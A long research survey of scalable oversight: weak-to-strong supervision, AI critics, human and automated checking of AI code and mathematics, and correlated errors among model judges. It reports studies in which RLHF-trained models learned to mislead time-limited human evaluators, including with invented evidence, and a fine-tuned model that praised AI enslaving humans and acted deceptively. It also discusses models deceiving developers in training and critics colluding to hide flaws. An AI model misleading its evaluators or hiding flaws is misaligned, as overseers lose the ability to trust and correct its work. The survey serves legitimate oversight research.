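A weak model that can't supply reliable labels may still give useful criticism of a stronger model's answer. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a small model criticise a larger one's answers without solving the problem or deciding whether the answer was right. A critique might only point out a missing condition or a boundary case the answer should cover. The larger model then revised its answer, and could ignore bad advice.

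Without any training, critiques from a model with 3.8 billion parameters raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score on following explicit instructions from 61.6% to 72.1%. On difficult multiple-choice science questions, accuracy on the first attempt rose only from 50.5% to 52.0%, while the chance that at least one of 16 attempts was right rose from 83.8% to 90.4%. But critiques that merely made the model change its answer more often would also raise that chance, because more varied guesses are more likely to include the right option.

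Part of the improvement in following instructions probably came from revising rather than from the critiques. Jin and colleagues also reused critiques that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, where they could find any. With these critiques and 16 attempts per instruction, the model succeeded at least once 88.0% of the time, compared with 77.8% without revision and 90.9% with the most helpful critiques. Having the larger model revise its answers with no critique, or with one of its own, would show how much the small model contributed.

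They next trained the larger model to do without the critic. For each answer, they trained the token probabilities the model gave without the critique towards those it gave with the critique. Average accuracy on instructions rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On the science questions, it rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of training.

Jin and colleagues kept a critique for training only if the revised answer passed a check for correctness, so their training relied on ground truth as well as weak supervision. The experiments support the idea that a weak model can sometimes give a stronger one useful guidance, but they don't show that developers can tell good critiques from bad ones when they don't know the right answer.

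*Weak-to-strong Generalization via Formative Learning from Student Demonstrations & Teacher Evaluation*, a 2025 workshop paper, argues that students copy their teachers' mistakes because training on weak labels implicitly pulls them towards the weak model's behaviour. In its method, the student instead writes its own answers and the teacher evaluates them. Training keeps the student close to its starting point, much as the KL penalty does in RLHF. The paper reports significantly better results than existing methods and more robustness to unreliable feedback. The method depends on the assumption that a weaker model can judge a stronger model's answers.

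### Unfamiliar data and systematic error

In the basic experiments, the teacher labels the same kind of examples it learned from, but people supervising advanced AI systems would often have to judge unfamiliar work. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, trained a teacher on ordinary photographs and had it label photographs corrupted in 19 different ways. For 11 of the 19 corruptions, the student was less accurate than its teacher.

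Jeon and colleagues' remedy is to use several teachers and have the student learn how much weight to give each one. The student first trains only on examples where all the teachers agree, because an untrained student might give the most weight to whichever teacher happened to agree with it. Training then alternates between adjusting the student to fit the teachers' combined labels and adjusting the teachers' weights to fit the student. They report that the student usually gave the most weight to the most accurate teacher without any information about accuracy, and that the method beat the best alternative by more than 30% on unfamiliar data. They also tested it on chatbot preferences, with teachers that had learned about helpfulness supervising a student on harmlessness.

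The method should work less well if all the teachers make the same mistake. They would then agree on it, and the student would learn the mistake in the first stage as an easy example. The teachers in the main experiments differed only in their random starting points, whereas human supervisors might share culture, training and blind spots.

Recent theory gives a similar account of errors that don't average out. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) analyses teachers and students that fit linear functions, and finds that if the teacher can't represent part of the truth, training on its labels makes the student discard that part, even when the student could have learned it. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) concludes that developers choosing between teachers should consider which errors a particular student will inherit, not just how many errors each teacher makes. A teacher that is wrong 20% of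 the time at random may be better than one that is wrong 10% of the time in a way the student readily learns.

Several proposed remedies try to identify wrong labels. *Trust Functions* (2026) estimates which labels are wrong from the teacher's internal activations. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies teachers and data with a systematic bias, such as a link between the label and a demographic trait. It retrains the student on the examples the student is most confident about. This seems likely to help if the student is less confident where it has picked up the bias, but could worsen the results if it isn't.

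### Telling the model how its evaluator is biased

When developers know what is wrong with their feedback, they can tell the model. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) attached a description of the evaluator to every training example. After training, they described a better evaluator than any the model had encountered and hoped the model would behave as if that evaluator were judging it.

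In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on political writing with a progressive or conservative slant, included a description of the slant in each prompt, and then asked the model for unbiased writing. Another model judged the results even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% for a model trained on the same writing without the descriptions. Shuffling the descriptions so they no longer matched the writing removed the benefit, so the extra text alone wasn't responsible.

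However, the original model scored 82.0% before this training. The slanted examples lowered the score a lot, and the descriptions prevented a little under half of that drop. Harris and colleagues note that the original model refused more often, and that the model judging even-handedness came from the same family as the one that wrote the training examples. They treat the figures as showing only the direction of the effect.

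In the other experiment, a model had to decide whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was right. It earned 1 point for correcting a wrong answer and between 0.5 and 1.5 points for wrongly agreeing, depending on how suggestible the evaluator was. If these values were evenly spread, a model that couldn't see them would earn as much on average by agreeing with wrong answers as by correcting them. Training with the evaluator's suggestibility in the prompt, and then describing an evaluator with no suggestibility, lowered the rate of false agreement from 47.9% to 21.6%. The results varied widely, and in three of the nine runs the model never lost its original tendency to agree.

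The addition experiment is less demanding than it appears, because correcting the user earned more reward than agreeing whenever suggestibility was below 1. The model was therefore rewarded for the right behaviour over about half of the range, and then had to extend that behaviour to even stricter evaluators. The political experiment included no balanced writing, so it is the better test of whether a model can go beyond the feedback it received.

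Developers must be able to describe the evaluator's flaw. Burns and colleagues describe weak-to-strong supervision as a particularly hard case of removing bias, because the supervisor's bias is unknown. For example, if a human judge can't tell that a convincing proof is wrong, the developers won't know to describe the judge as someone who accepts such proofs.

### Which claims these experiments test

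| Study | What the supervisor provides | What the experiment tests |
|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | Answers, moves or preferences, before the student trains | Whether imperfect labels bring out what the student knows; none of the four claims directly |
| *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* | Reliable supervision on easy problems only | The same-model and weaker-judge claims on hard problems, and the optimisation claim in a few training runs |
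| Wen and colleagues | A weak model's verdicts | Whether a strong judge can learn from a weak one |
| Jin and colleagues | Critiques, filtered by correct answers during training | Whether a weak model can prompt useful revisions, which is less than the weaker-judge claim requires |
| Jeon and colleagues | Labels on unfamiliar data | Whether weak labels still help when the supervisor is out of its depth |
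| Harris and colleagues | Biased examples or rewards, with a description of the bias | Whether a model can generalise away from a fault its developers can name |

None of these studies trained a generator by reinforcement learning against a strong judge that had learned from a weak one. Wen and colleagues came close to producing such a judge on one preference dataset, and Sun and colleagues trained generators against a judge that had learned from reliable labels. A high PGR wouldn't show whether training a generator against a weakly supervised judge works, because PGR measures the judge's accuracy on a fixed set of examples, while training would push the generator toward outputs that the judge overrates.

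## How well people check the work of AI systems

People can also come to overrate a generator's outputs. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF causes this. The researchers trained models with about 7 billion parameters and had people grade each model's answers from before and after training, without telling the graders which answers came from which version.

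In one task, reading comprehension, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could run it on their own tests. The ground truth came from more thorough checks. Several people had answered each reading question with no time limit, and a correct program had to pass all of the dataset's tests for that problem, 34 on average.

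For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two models' replies. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they instead rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the dataset. This imitated human evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot.

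| Task and source of reward | Time limit | Wrong answers that people approved | Verdicts that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 3 minutes | 41.0% before RLHF, 65.1% after | 42.9% before, 58.5% after |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 3 minutes | 46.7% before, 70.2% after | 40.8% before, 48.2% after |
| Programming, two easy tests | 10 minutes | 29.6% before, 47.9% after | 31.3% before, 45.7% after |

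RLHF hardly changed how often the models were right, but people approved their answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often. In one of the reading experiments, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time on questions with two options, which is worse than chance. These results are direct evidence against the optimisation claim for people working under a time limit. The models had trained only against stand-ins for human judgement, but what they learned also worked on real people.

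The evaluators were still careful. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But the trained model's wrong programs often passed every test an evaluator thought of. They were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied more on testing. In the reading task, both versions of the model made up evidence, but the trained model's was more convincing.

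Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for answers that were actually correct. Those models did get better at the tasks, and when they were wrong they misled people far less often. So the flawed reward caused the problem, and reinforcement learning with a better reward largely avoided it.

At 250 words a minute, a passage of 5,000 tokens takes about 15 minutes to read, so an evaluator limited to three minutes had to rely heavily on the model's argument. People without a time limit had answered the same questions accurately enough for their answers to serve as the ground truth. Reliable checking was therefore possible, but it took more people and more time than developers usually pay for. The study used only one time limit per task, so it doesn't show how much a few more minutes would have helped.

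### Help from a model

More time doesn't always make people reliable. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), experienced programmers had a median of about 50 minutes per piece of code, and language models still found substantially more of the bugs.

McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI needed to know which bugs there were to find, so they paid contractors to plant subtle ones in code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors described each bug and checked that a model critic missed it at least once in three attempts. Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience in Python, then reviewed the code and could run it. Both ordinary ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to write critiques, caught many more of the planted bugs than these reviewers did. The researchers think this was mainly because the reviewers made fewer comments. Some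 reviewers also didn't know enough about the software libraries involved, and some bugs were very hard to spot.

The critic models reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems much more often than people did, and the models that caught the most real bugs also tended to report the most nonexistent ones. In a further test, contractors began with CriticGPT's comments already filled in and could delete, edit or add to them. Their critiques were substantially more complete than those of people working alone, and about as complete as CriticGPT's. They also contained fewer nonexistent bugs and trivial problems than CriticGPT's, but more than those of people working alone.

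So the model did most of the finding, and the person removed some of its false alarms. This fits the earlier argument that people can confirm a flaw more easily than find one, and it fits the evidence that Saunders and colleagues' critics helped people with summaries. It also shows that confirmation isn't perfectly reliable. According to The Decoder's *CriticGPT*, OpenAI reported that people with the critic's help gave better assessments than people without it 60% of the time. If the help made no difference, the figure would be 50%.

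CriticGPT was also run on ChatGPT training data that a human labeller had rated "flawless". When it flagged a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of these cases judged that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique, they found a problem that serious in 6% of them. This comparison overstates CriticGPT's advantage, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged. If it had flagged a quarter of the answers, 6% of all the answers would have been downgraded, the same share as with a second reviewer alone. There was no ground truth for these answers, so persuasive but mistaken critiques could have caused some of the downgrades.

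McAleese and colleagues assume that better labels will produce a better generator, because testing this directly would have been too expensive. They warn that critics could replace some human biases with new ones, and that these biases, being consistent, would be worse for training than random mistakes.

More recent evidence on AI assistance comes from peer review, where the work under review is mostly human. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. The AI reviews were useful, since the scientists rated as correct 81.8% of the criticisms that AI reviewers raised and human reviewers didn't. But a second AI reviewer adds less than a second person would, because two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers.

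People also have to act on the help they get from AI. The AAAI-26 conference on artificial intelligence supplied an AI review alongside the human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that 53.9% of survey respondents found the AI reviews useful, but only 13.8% said that the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper. Neither study measured whether the final decisions were more accurate. Flaws in a human paper may also be easier to spot than flaws in the output of a model trained on human approval.

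### Code review at work

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a software company where AI reduced the effort of writing code but not the effort of human review. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI tools to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before merging it. The study followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored, and the average active developer was opening 44 a month, up from 21.

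The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of human reviewers grew 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Approvals without comment stayed at about half. The share covered by automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

People commented on more pull requests after the change, although the percentage that received a human comment fell. For every 100 pull requests before the change, there were 310 by the end, and the number with a human comment rose from about 39 to about 65. The number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99.

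Quality did not visibly decline. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such measures miss many defects and any long-term damage to the code. Someone has to notice a flaw before undoing the change, so flaws missed in a thinner review may not appear in these figures. The study therefore gives only weak evidence of how well people checked the code, though its evidence of how much they checked is strong.

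It also suggests that AI-authored code is no quicker to check than other code. Once a person had started reviewing, AI-authored changes took about 20% longer to merge than other changes by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. This could be because the AI-authored changes were more complicated in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

OpenAI had already made automated review a routine part of its own engineering. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe a reviewer that can explore all the code in a project and run it. They found that both abilities helped it catch more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms. They deliberately let it miss some bugs in exchange for being right more often, because developers ignore a tool that wastes their time. Suppose a comment is right with probability $p$. They want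 to maximise

$$p\,C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{checking}} - (1-p)\,C_{\text{false alarm}},$$

where the $C$ terms are the cost that a correct comment saves, the cost of checking it, and the further damage from a false alarm. If a correct comment saves an hour, checking takes ten minutes and a false alarm wastes another fifteen, then a comment that is right 60% of the time is worth 20 minutes. One that is right 20% of the time costs 10. The best reviewer for a busy developer is therefore different from the best one for training, where Trębacz and colleagues accept false alarms in order to catch as many errors as possible.

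They also tested whether checking a change can take much less computation than writing it. They argue that writing a correct change often requires a broad search, while showing that a change is wrong may take only a well-chosen check. The reviewer found a large share of a set of known serious problems using a small fraction of the generator's computation. But that set came from an earlier model's comments that people had confirmed, so a reviewer could find every problem in it and still miss those that neither the earlier model nor the people had noticed. The experiment therefore supports the claim that checking can take little computation, but provides much less evidence about how reliable it is.

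The reviewer and the code generator were the same underlying model. The reviewer found fewer of the known problems in model-written code than in human-written code, and its performance on model-written code fell faster when it had less computation. In use, 46% of its comments on changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent led the author to alter the code, compared with 53% for human-written changes. Trębacz and colleagues consider these rates similar enough to suggest that oversight isn't weakening much, though they acknowledge that no clean measurement exists. The rates measure how often people found a comment worth acting on, but not how many bugs the reviewer missed. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance on a clean review "a serious risk".

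### When a program does the checking

Automated tests take little effort to run and aren't affected by fatigue, but their reliability depends on what they cover. The programming experiment by Wen and colleagues shows this within a single task. Rewarding the model for passing two easy tests taught it to write incorrect programs that people approved. A model trained to pass all of the roughly 34 tests, which was the standard of correctness, improved.

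But people write the tests and answer keys, and they make mistakes. OpenAI's 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming tasks, found tests that reject correct solutions. Epoch AI's June 2026 revision of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, corrected errors in 42% of the problems. If 5% of the answer keys are wrong, a model that is always right scores 95%, and a model trained on those keys earns more reward by matching the errors. Both collections were meant to be made with special care, so ordinary test suites probably contain errors too.

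Mathematicians can write a theorem and its proof in the programming language Lean so that a computer can check every step. A successful check covers all cases of the theorem, while any finite number of tests could miss some.

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, published on 6 October 2026, allows a comparison of results with and without Lean proofs. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, and the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

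For the other 58%, checking takes longer in practice than producing, the reverse of the usual relation. The model takes a few hours per result, while experts may need months or years to confirm a major one. This doesn't contradict the original claim that checking is easier than producing, since a mathematician would probably have needed even longer to find the proofs. But developers compare the cost of an hour of human checking with the cost of the computation that produces the next manuscript, and the checking is more expensive.

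The manuscripts' style makes them even harder to check. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Giving low scores to anything the judge can't follow would have been a safe policy for these manuscripts, but it might have discarded correct solutions to problems people have worked on for decades.

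OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* repeats OpenAI's statement that its internal audit found the problems, while Infobae credits outside experts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most worried about the results without Lean proofs.

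Three withdrawals out of 722 is a rate of 0.4%, but this counts only problems that somebody had found by the next day. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports a more thorough search. OSVerify, a checking tool that runs on leading language models, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints that claimed progress on a central problem. OpenAI's internal review had missed these mistakes, and experts confirmed them, although the main conclusions survived revision.

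The *Notes* also describe a proof that GPT-6 Pro drafted and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reviewed. OSVerify then found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong, but OSVerify found another error that invalidated the proof. Three clean reviews from closely related models were evidently much weaker evidence than three independent ones would have been. These are individual cases, so they don't show how often OSVerify itself misses errors or raises false alarms.

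### What a formal proof leaves to check

People don't have to search hundreds of pages for a sign error when a proof is written in Lean. They only have to check that the formal statement and its definitions mean what they should, which is usually far less to read than the proof. A model can also translate a proof into Lean fairly quickly. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports OpenAI's statement that its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, took about 88 hours to find and 17 more to formalise and verify.

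A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes doesn't match the proof in the accompanying paper, according to *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* in Hindustan Times. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, the theorem is as secure as before, but no computer has checked the proof that mathematicians read in the paper.

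A dispute over another result concerns the theorem itself. In October, OpenAI announced that a model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework that underlies much of particle physics. Proving existence is part of another famous prize problem. The committee of physicists overseeing the proof later released its Lean code. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a highly critical blog post, argues that the code establishes only a weak form of existence, which the official problem description excludes unless the proof also establishes further properties. If this is right, Lean correctly verified a less important theorem than the announcement implied. Only a specialist can see the difference, and only by looking at the theorem's statement instead of its proof.

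Other claims in a paper are never formally checked. *K2-Horizon* (2026) points out that formal checks miss exaggerations in the surrounding text about what a result shows, and that most mathematics written by models comes with no such check. Formal checks also don't test whether a result is original. Scientific American reports that two of the most exciting results in an earlier OpenAI paper used existing ideas without properly citing them, although the company had said there had been no progress on the main problems for at least a decade. Experts who knew the literature found this by reading nearly 250 pages.

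### Research without an answer key

Most machine learning research has neither a formal proof nor a complete set of tests, so Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, looked for the most knowledgeable judges available. They gave AI agents the research questions from two human-written papers that were not yet public, and asked the papers' authors to grade what the agents wrote. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use per paper.

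The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, without human help, but both papers failed, scoring 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. One author objected that the agent had tested a few unsuccessful signals and concluded that no useful signal existed. Another wrote that the experiments and methods were "bizarre, and hard to understand". A second run of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems.

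These verdicts are probably reliable, since the authors had spent months on the same questions, but they knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues chose them as graders because ordinary peer review is much less dependable, as the disagreements between NeurIPS committees suggest. The study covers only two papers because grading in this depth takes experts days.

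The agents also had access to AI reviewers. One, a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. Many of its criticisms matched the authors', which Kirgis and colleagues take as a sign that models may judge research better than they produce it. But they note that both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. Testing whether the reviewer can tell good papers from bad would require including some good ones.

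Even accurate criticism didn't help the agents much. The AI reviews listed the fatal problems among many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. They usually added caveats and narrowed their claims when they should have redesigned the study. Another AI reviewer, the most lenient one available, recommended accepting early drafts. Nobody had trained the agents against that reviewer, but both still gave its opinion too much weight and cited it in their final reports.

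Much of the alignment research that Leike wanted AI systems to do would be more like these two papers than like a theorem in Lean. A model that can produce a paper in six days can also produce many at once. People could check all of them as quickly as conference reviewers do, or check a few as carefully as these authors did.

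## Failure modes that the training methods share

If no single way of training or checking a model is reliable, developers can combine several and hope that each catches what the others miss. Dung and Mai call this defence in depth, a principle that engineers apply to nuclear power plants and other dangerous systems. In their example, ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail only once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if they always failed together.

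Partial overlap in what two checks miss also lets more flaws through. Suppose each check misses 10% of flaws. If their misses are independent, together they miss 1%. If the second check misses 60% of the flaws the first one missed, together they miss 6%.

Using the first check as the reward makes this worse, because the generator learns to avoid only the flaws it catches. In the extreme case, the first check misses every remaining flaw. The second check then misses 60% of the generator's flaws, up from 10% before training.

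### Seven methods and seven failure modes

In October 2025, Dung and Mai asked how far seven safety methods share failure modes, the conditions under which a method may fail. Besides RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong supervision, they considered:

- debate, in which two models argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge
- representation engineering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal activations
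- iterated amplification, in which a person splits a hard task into parts for weaker AI systems, then trains those systems to do the whole task
- Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains observations and answers questions but doesn't act in the world

The table gives their verdicts on the three training methods. "Yes" means that the condition could make the method fail.

| Condition | RLHF | RLAIF | Weak-to-strong | Dung and Mai's reason |
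|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept extra cost or weaker performance for safety | No | No | No | All three are cheap and fit existing ways of training |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Yes | Yes | Yes | People can't judge work far beyond their own ability, and an AI judge or teacher may be too far behind the new model |
| Models start deceiving their developers early in training | Yes | Yes | Yes | A model could behave well in training to avoid being changed |
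| AI systems collude | No | Yes | Yes | RLHF takes its judgements from many people, while the other two involve several AI systems |
| Something triggers emergent misalignment, in which narrow training causes broad misbehaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | It has appeared in models trained with RLHF, and nothing in the other methods seems to prevent it |
| Evaluation isn't much easier than generation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Feedback would become inaccurate before models got far beyond human ability |
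| Training for good behaviour generalises dangerously | Yes | Yes | Yes | A model may be honest in training but not in new situations |

Dung and Mai rate RLAIF and weak-to-strong supervision identically on failure modes, and RLHF differs from them only on collusion. They argue that the methods overlap because all three rely on the usual sequence of pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, and all three assume that evaluation is easier than generation. The training sequence exposes them to sudden capability gains, early deception, emergent misalignment and dangerous generalisation. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on these methods alone carries high risk.

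### How far to trust the marks

The marks are judgements rather than measurements, and a method gets the same mark whether a condition makes it fail 2% of the time or 90%. Two methods that share a condition could also fail on different examples. The marks therefore give reasons to expect correlated failures, but they don't give the size of the correlation, which the defence-in-depth calculation needs.

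That calculation also assumes that each technique would be enough by itself. Unlike a series of filters, training methods all change the parameters of the same network, so a later stage can undo what an earlier one achieved.

Some of the marks depend on how developers use the method. RLHF avoids the collusion problem only if people judge outputs without AI help. If they rely on AI critics, as in McAleese and colleagues' experiments, a critic could in principle hide the generator's flaws. In basic weak-to-strong supervision, the teacher finishes labelling before the student starts training, so the two have little chance to coordinate. If the teacher is a person, there may be no second AI system. The mark for sudden capability gains is also uncertain. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, as the gap between teacher and student widened, the student recovered a smaller share of it on chess puzzles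 but a larger share on language tasks.

According to both the preprint and the published version, nobody has shown that RLAIF works with a much weaker evaluator. Tao and Li's experiment only partly addresses this gap, because their small judge had learned from human comparisons and never scored the larger generators' outputs.

The preprint's table and text disagree in two places, and the published version has the same inconsistencies. In the table, iterated amplification is not prone to deception or collusion, but according to the text it may be prone to both. The table lists extreme capabilities as unclear for Scientist AI, while the text lists them as a failure mode. These errors affect the recommended alternatives but not the three training methods. Dung and Mai say Scientist AI and iterated amplification have the fewest failure modes, but according to the text, iterated amplification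 has four, twice as many as representation engineering.

### Errors that come from pretraining

Language models learn from much of the same text, so they probably pick up some of the same misconceptions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

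Using a judge from another company helps only a little. In Kim and colleagues' analysis of the 71 models, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they agreed on wrong answers about 13 points more often, regardless of which company made them. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

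Kim and colleagues also tried using one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others. This overrated models that were less accurate than the judge, especially those from the same company, because the judge marked wrong answers as correct when they matched its own. It also underrated more accurate models, because the judge marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong. A judge that compares each output with its own solution therefore can't reward a generator for becoming more accurate than the judge.

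The newest measurements are in Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. On 400 pairs of responses with a known better one, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91–93% accurate. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. If two checks each miss a share $e$ of flaws and their misses have correlation $\rho$, they jointly miss

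$$e^2 + \rho\, e(1-e).$$

With $e = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.56$, this comes to 6%, the same as in the opening example.

Adding judges of this kind therefore adds little new information. If the three judges' errors were independent, their majority vote would be right about 98% of the time. It was actually right 93.3% of the time, barely better than a single judge. Small open models shared far fewer errors with the leading models but were also much less accurate. Adding five of them to a panel of six leading models raised the majority vote's accuracy only from 90.0% to 91.5%.

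Wrong labels in the test set may explain part of the correlation, because good judges will all appear to make a mistake when the label is wrong. Suppose 2.5% of the labels are wrong and each judge independently makes mistakes on 5.5% of pairs. The judges would look about 92% accurate, and their errors would have a correlation of about 0.27 without any shared blind spot. Hossain and colleagues found that random label errors made little difference for ten judges built from small open models. But those judges were wrong so often that a few bad labels would have little effect on the correlation.

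The reasons for the remaining overlap are also uncertain. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of automatic judge. The data were insufficient to distinguish shared training from other explanations, such as unstated conventions among the human raters or a tendency of every judge to read the instructions too literally.

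### Judges that favour their own kind

Researchers had already found that model judges tend to prefer their own outputs. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked whether judges also favour other models that resemble them. Their measure of similarity subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}.$$

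On yes-or-no questions, two independent models that are each 90% accurate will agree 82% of the time. If they actually agree 91% of the time, $\kappa$ is $0.09/0.18$, or 0.5. (The full measure also uses the probabilities that the models give to each option.)

Nine judge models marked other models' free-text answers without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, and the average correlation between similarity and marks was 0.84. More accurate models also tended to be more similar to the judges, but the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65 after adjusting for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was ten points more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

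A judge's bias toward replies from models similar to itself can badly distort a leaderboard, but it works differently in RLAIF. The two replies in a comparison usually come from the same generator, so a fixed bonus for similar models would raise both scores equally and cancel out. The judge's tendency to approve mistakes it would make itself doesn't cancel out, and it should matter most when the judge and generator share a base model.

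Similarity between teacher and student also limits weak-to-strong supervision. Goel and colleagues trained 12 pairs of small and larger open models on 15 language tasks. Students gained more on tasks where they initially resembled their teachers less, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Adjusting for the difference in accuracy between teacher and student weakened the correlation to −0.35, so that difference may explain most of the raw relationship.

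On average, the students' accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%. Their teachers scored 79.2%, and training on correct labels gave 86.3%, so the average performance gap recovered was about 0.46. The students also correctly answered 42% of the questions that their teachers got right but students trained on correct labels got wrong. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, but the result suggests that the teachers' labels transfer new knowledge to the students as well as eliciting knowledge they already have. A teacher whose knowledge has the same gaps as its student's can transfer less.

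Across 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when different companies developed them. They note that their evidence is correlational, because nobody yet knows how to make a model less similar to others without making it less capable. Still, the trend is a problem for AI oversight, because people will rely on model judges most where they can't find the mistakes themselves.

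### Mistakes and traits that fine-tuning passes on

Supervised fine-tuning rewards a model for reproducing its examples, including the wrong ones. If the demonstrator answers one kind of question wrongly 20% of the time, the next-token loss is lowest when the model also answers it wrongly 20% of the time. Later feedback could correct this, but developers often get the demonstrations and the feedback from the same model, as in Sharma and colleagues' experiments with GPT-4. That model may then approve its own mistakes when the trained model repeats them.

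Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that seems unrelated to the training examples. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. When asked about other subjects, the model praised the enslavement of humans by AI, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively. It gave misaligned answers to a selected set of questions about 20% of the time, while the original model almost never did. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the model had apparently learned from the intention the examples implied. Later researchers traced the effect to internal features associated with villainous characters, which the model had presumably learned in pretraining.

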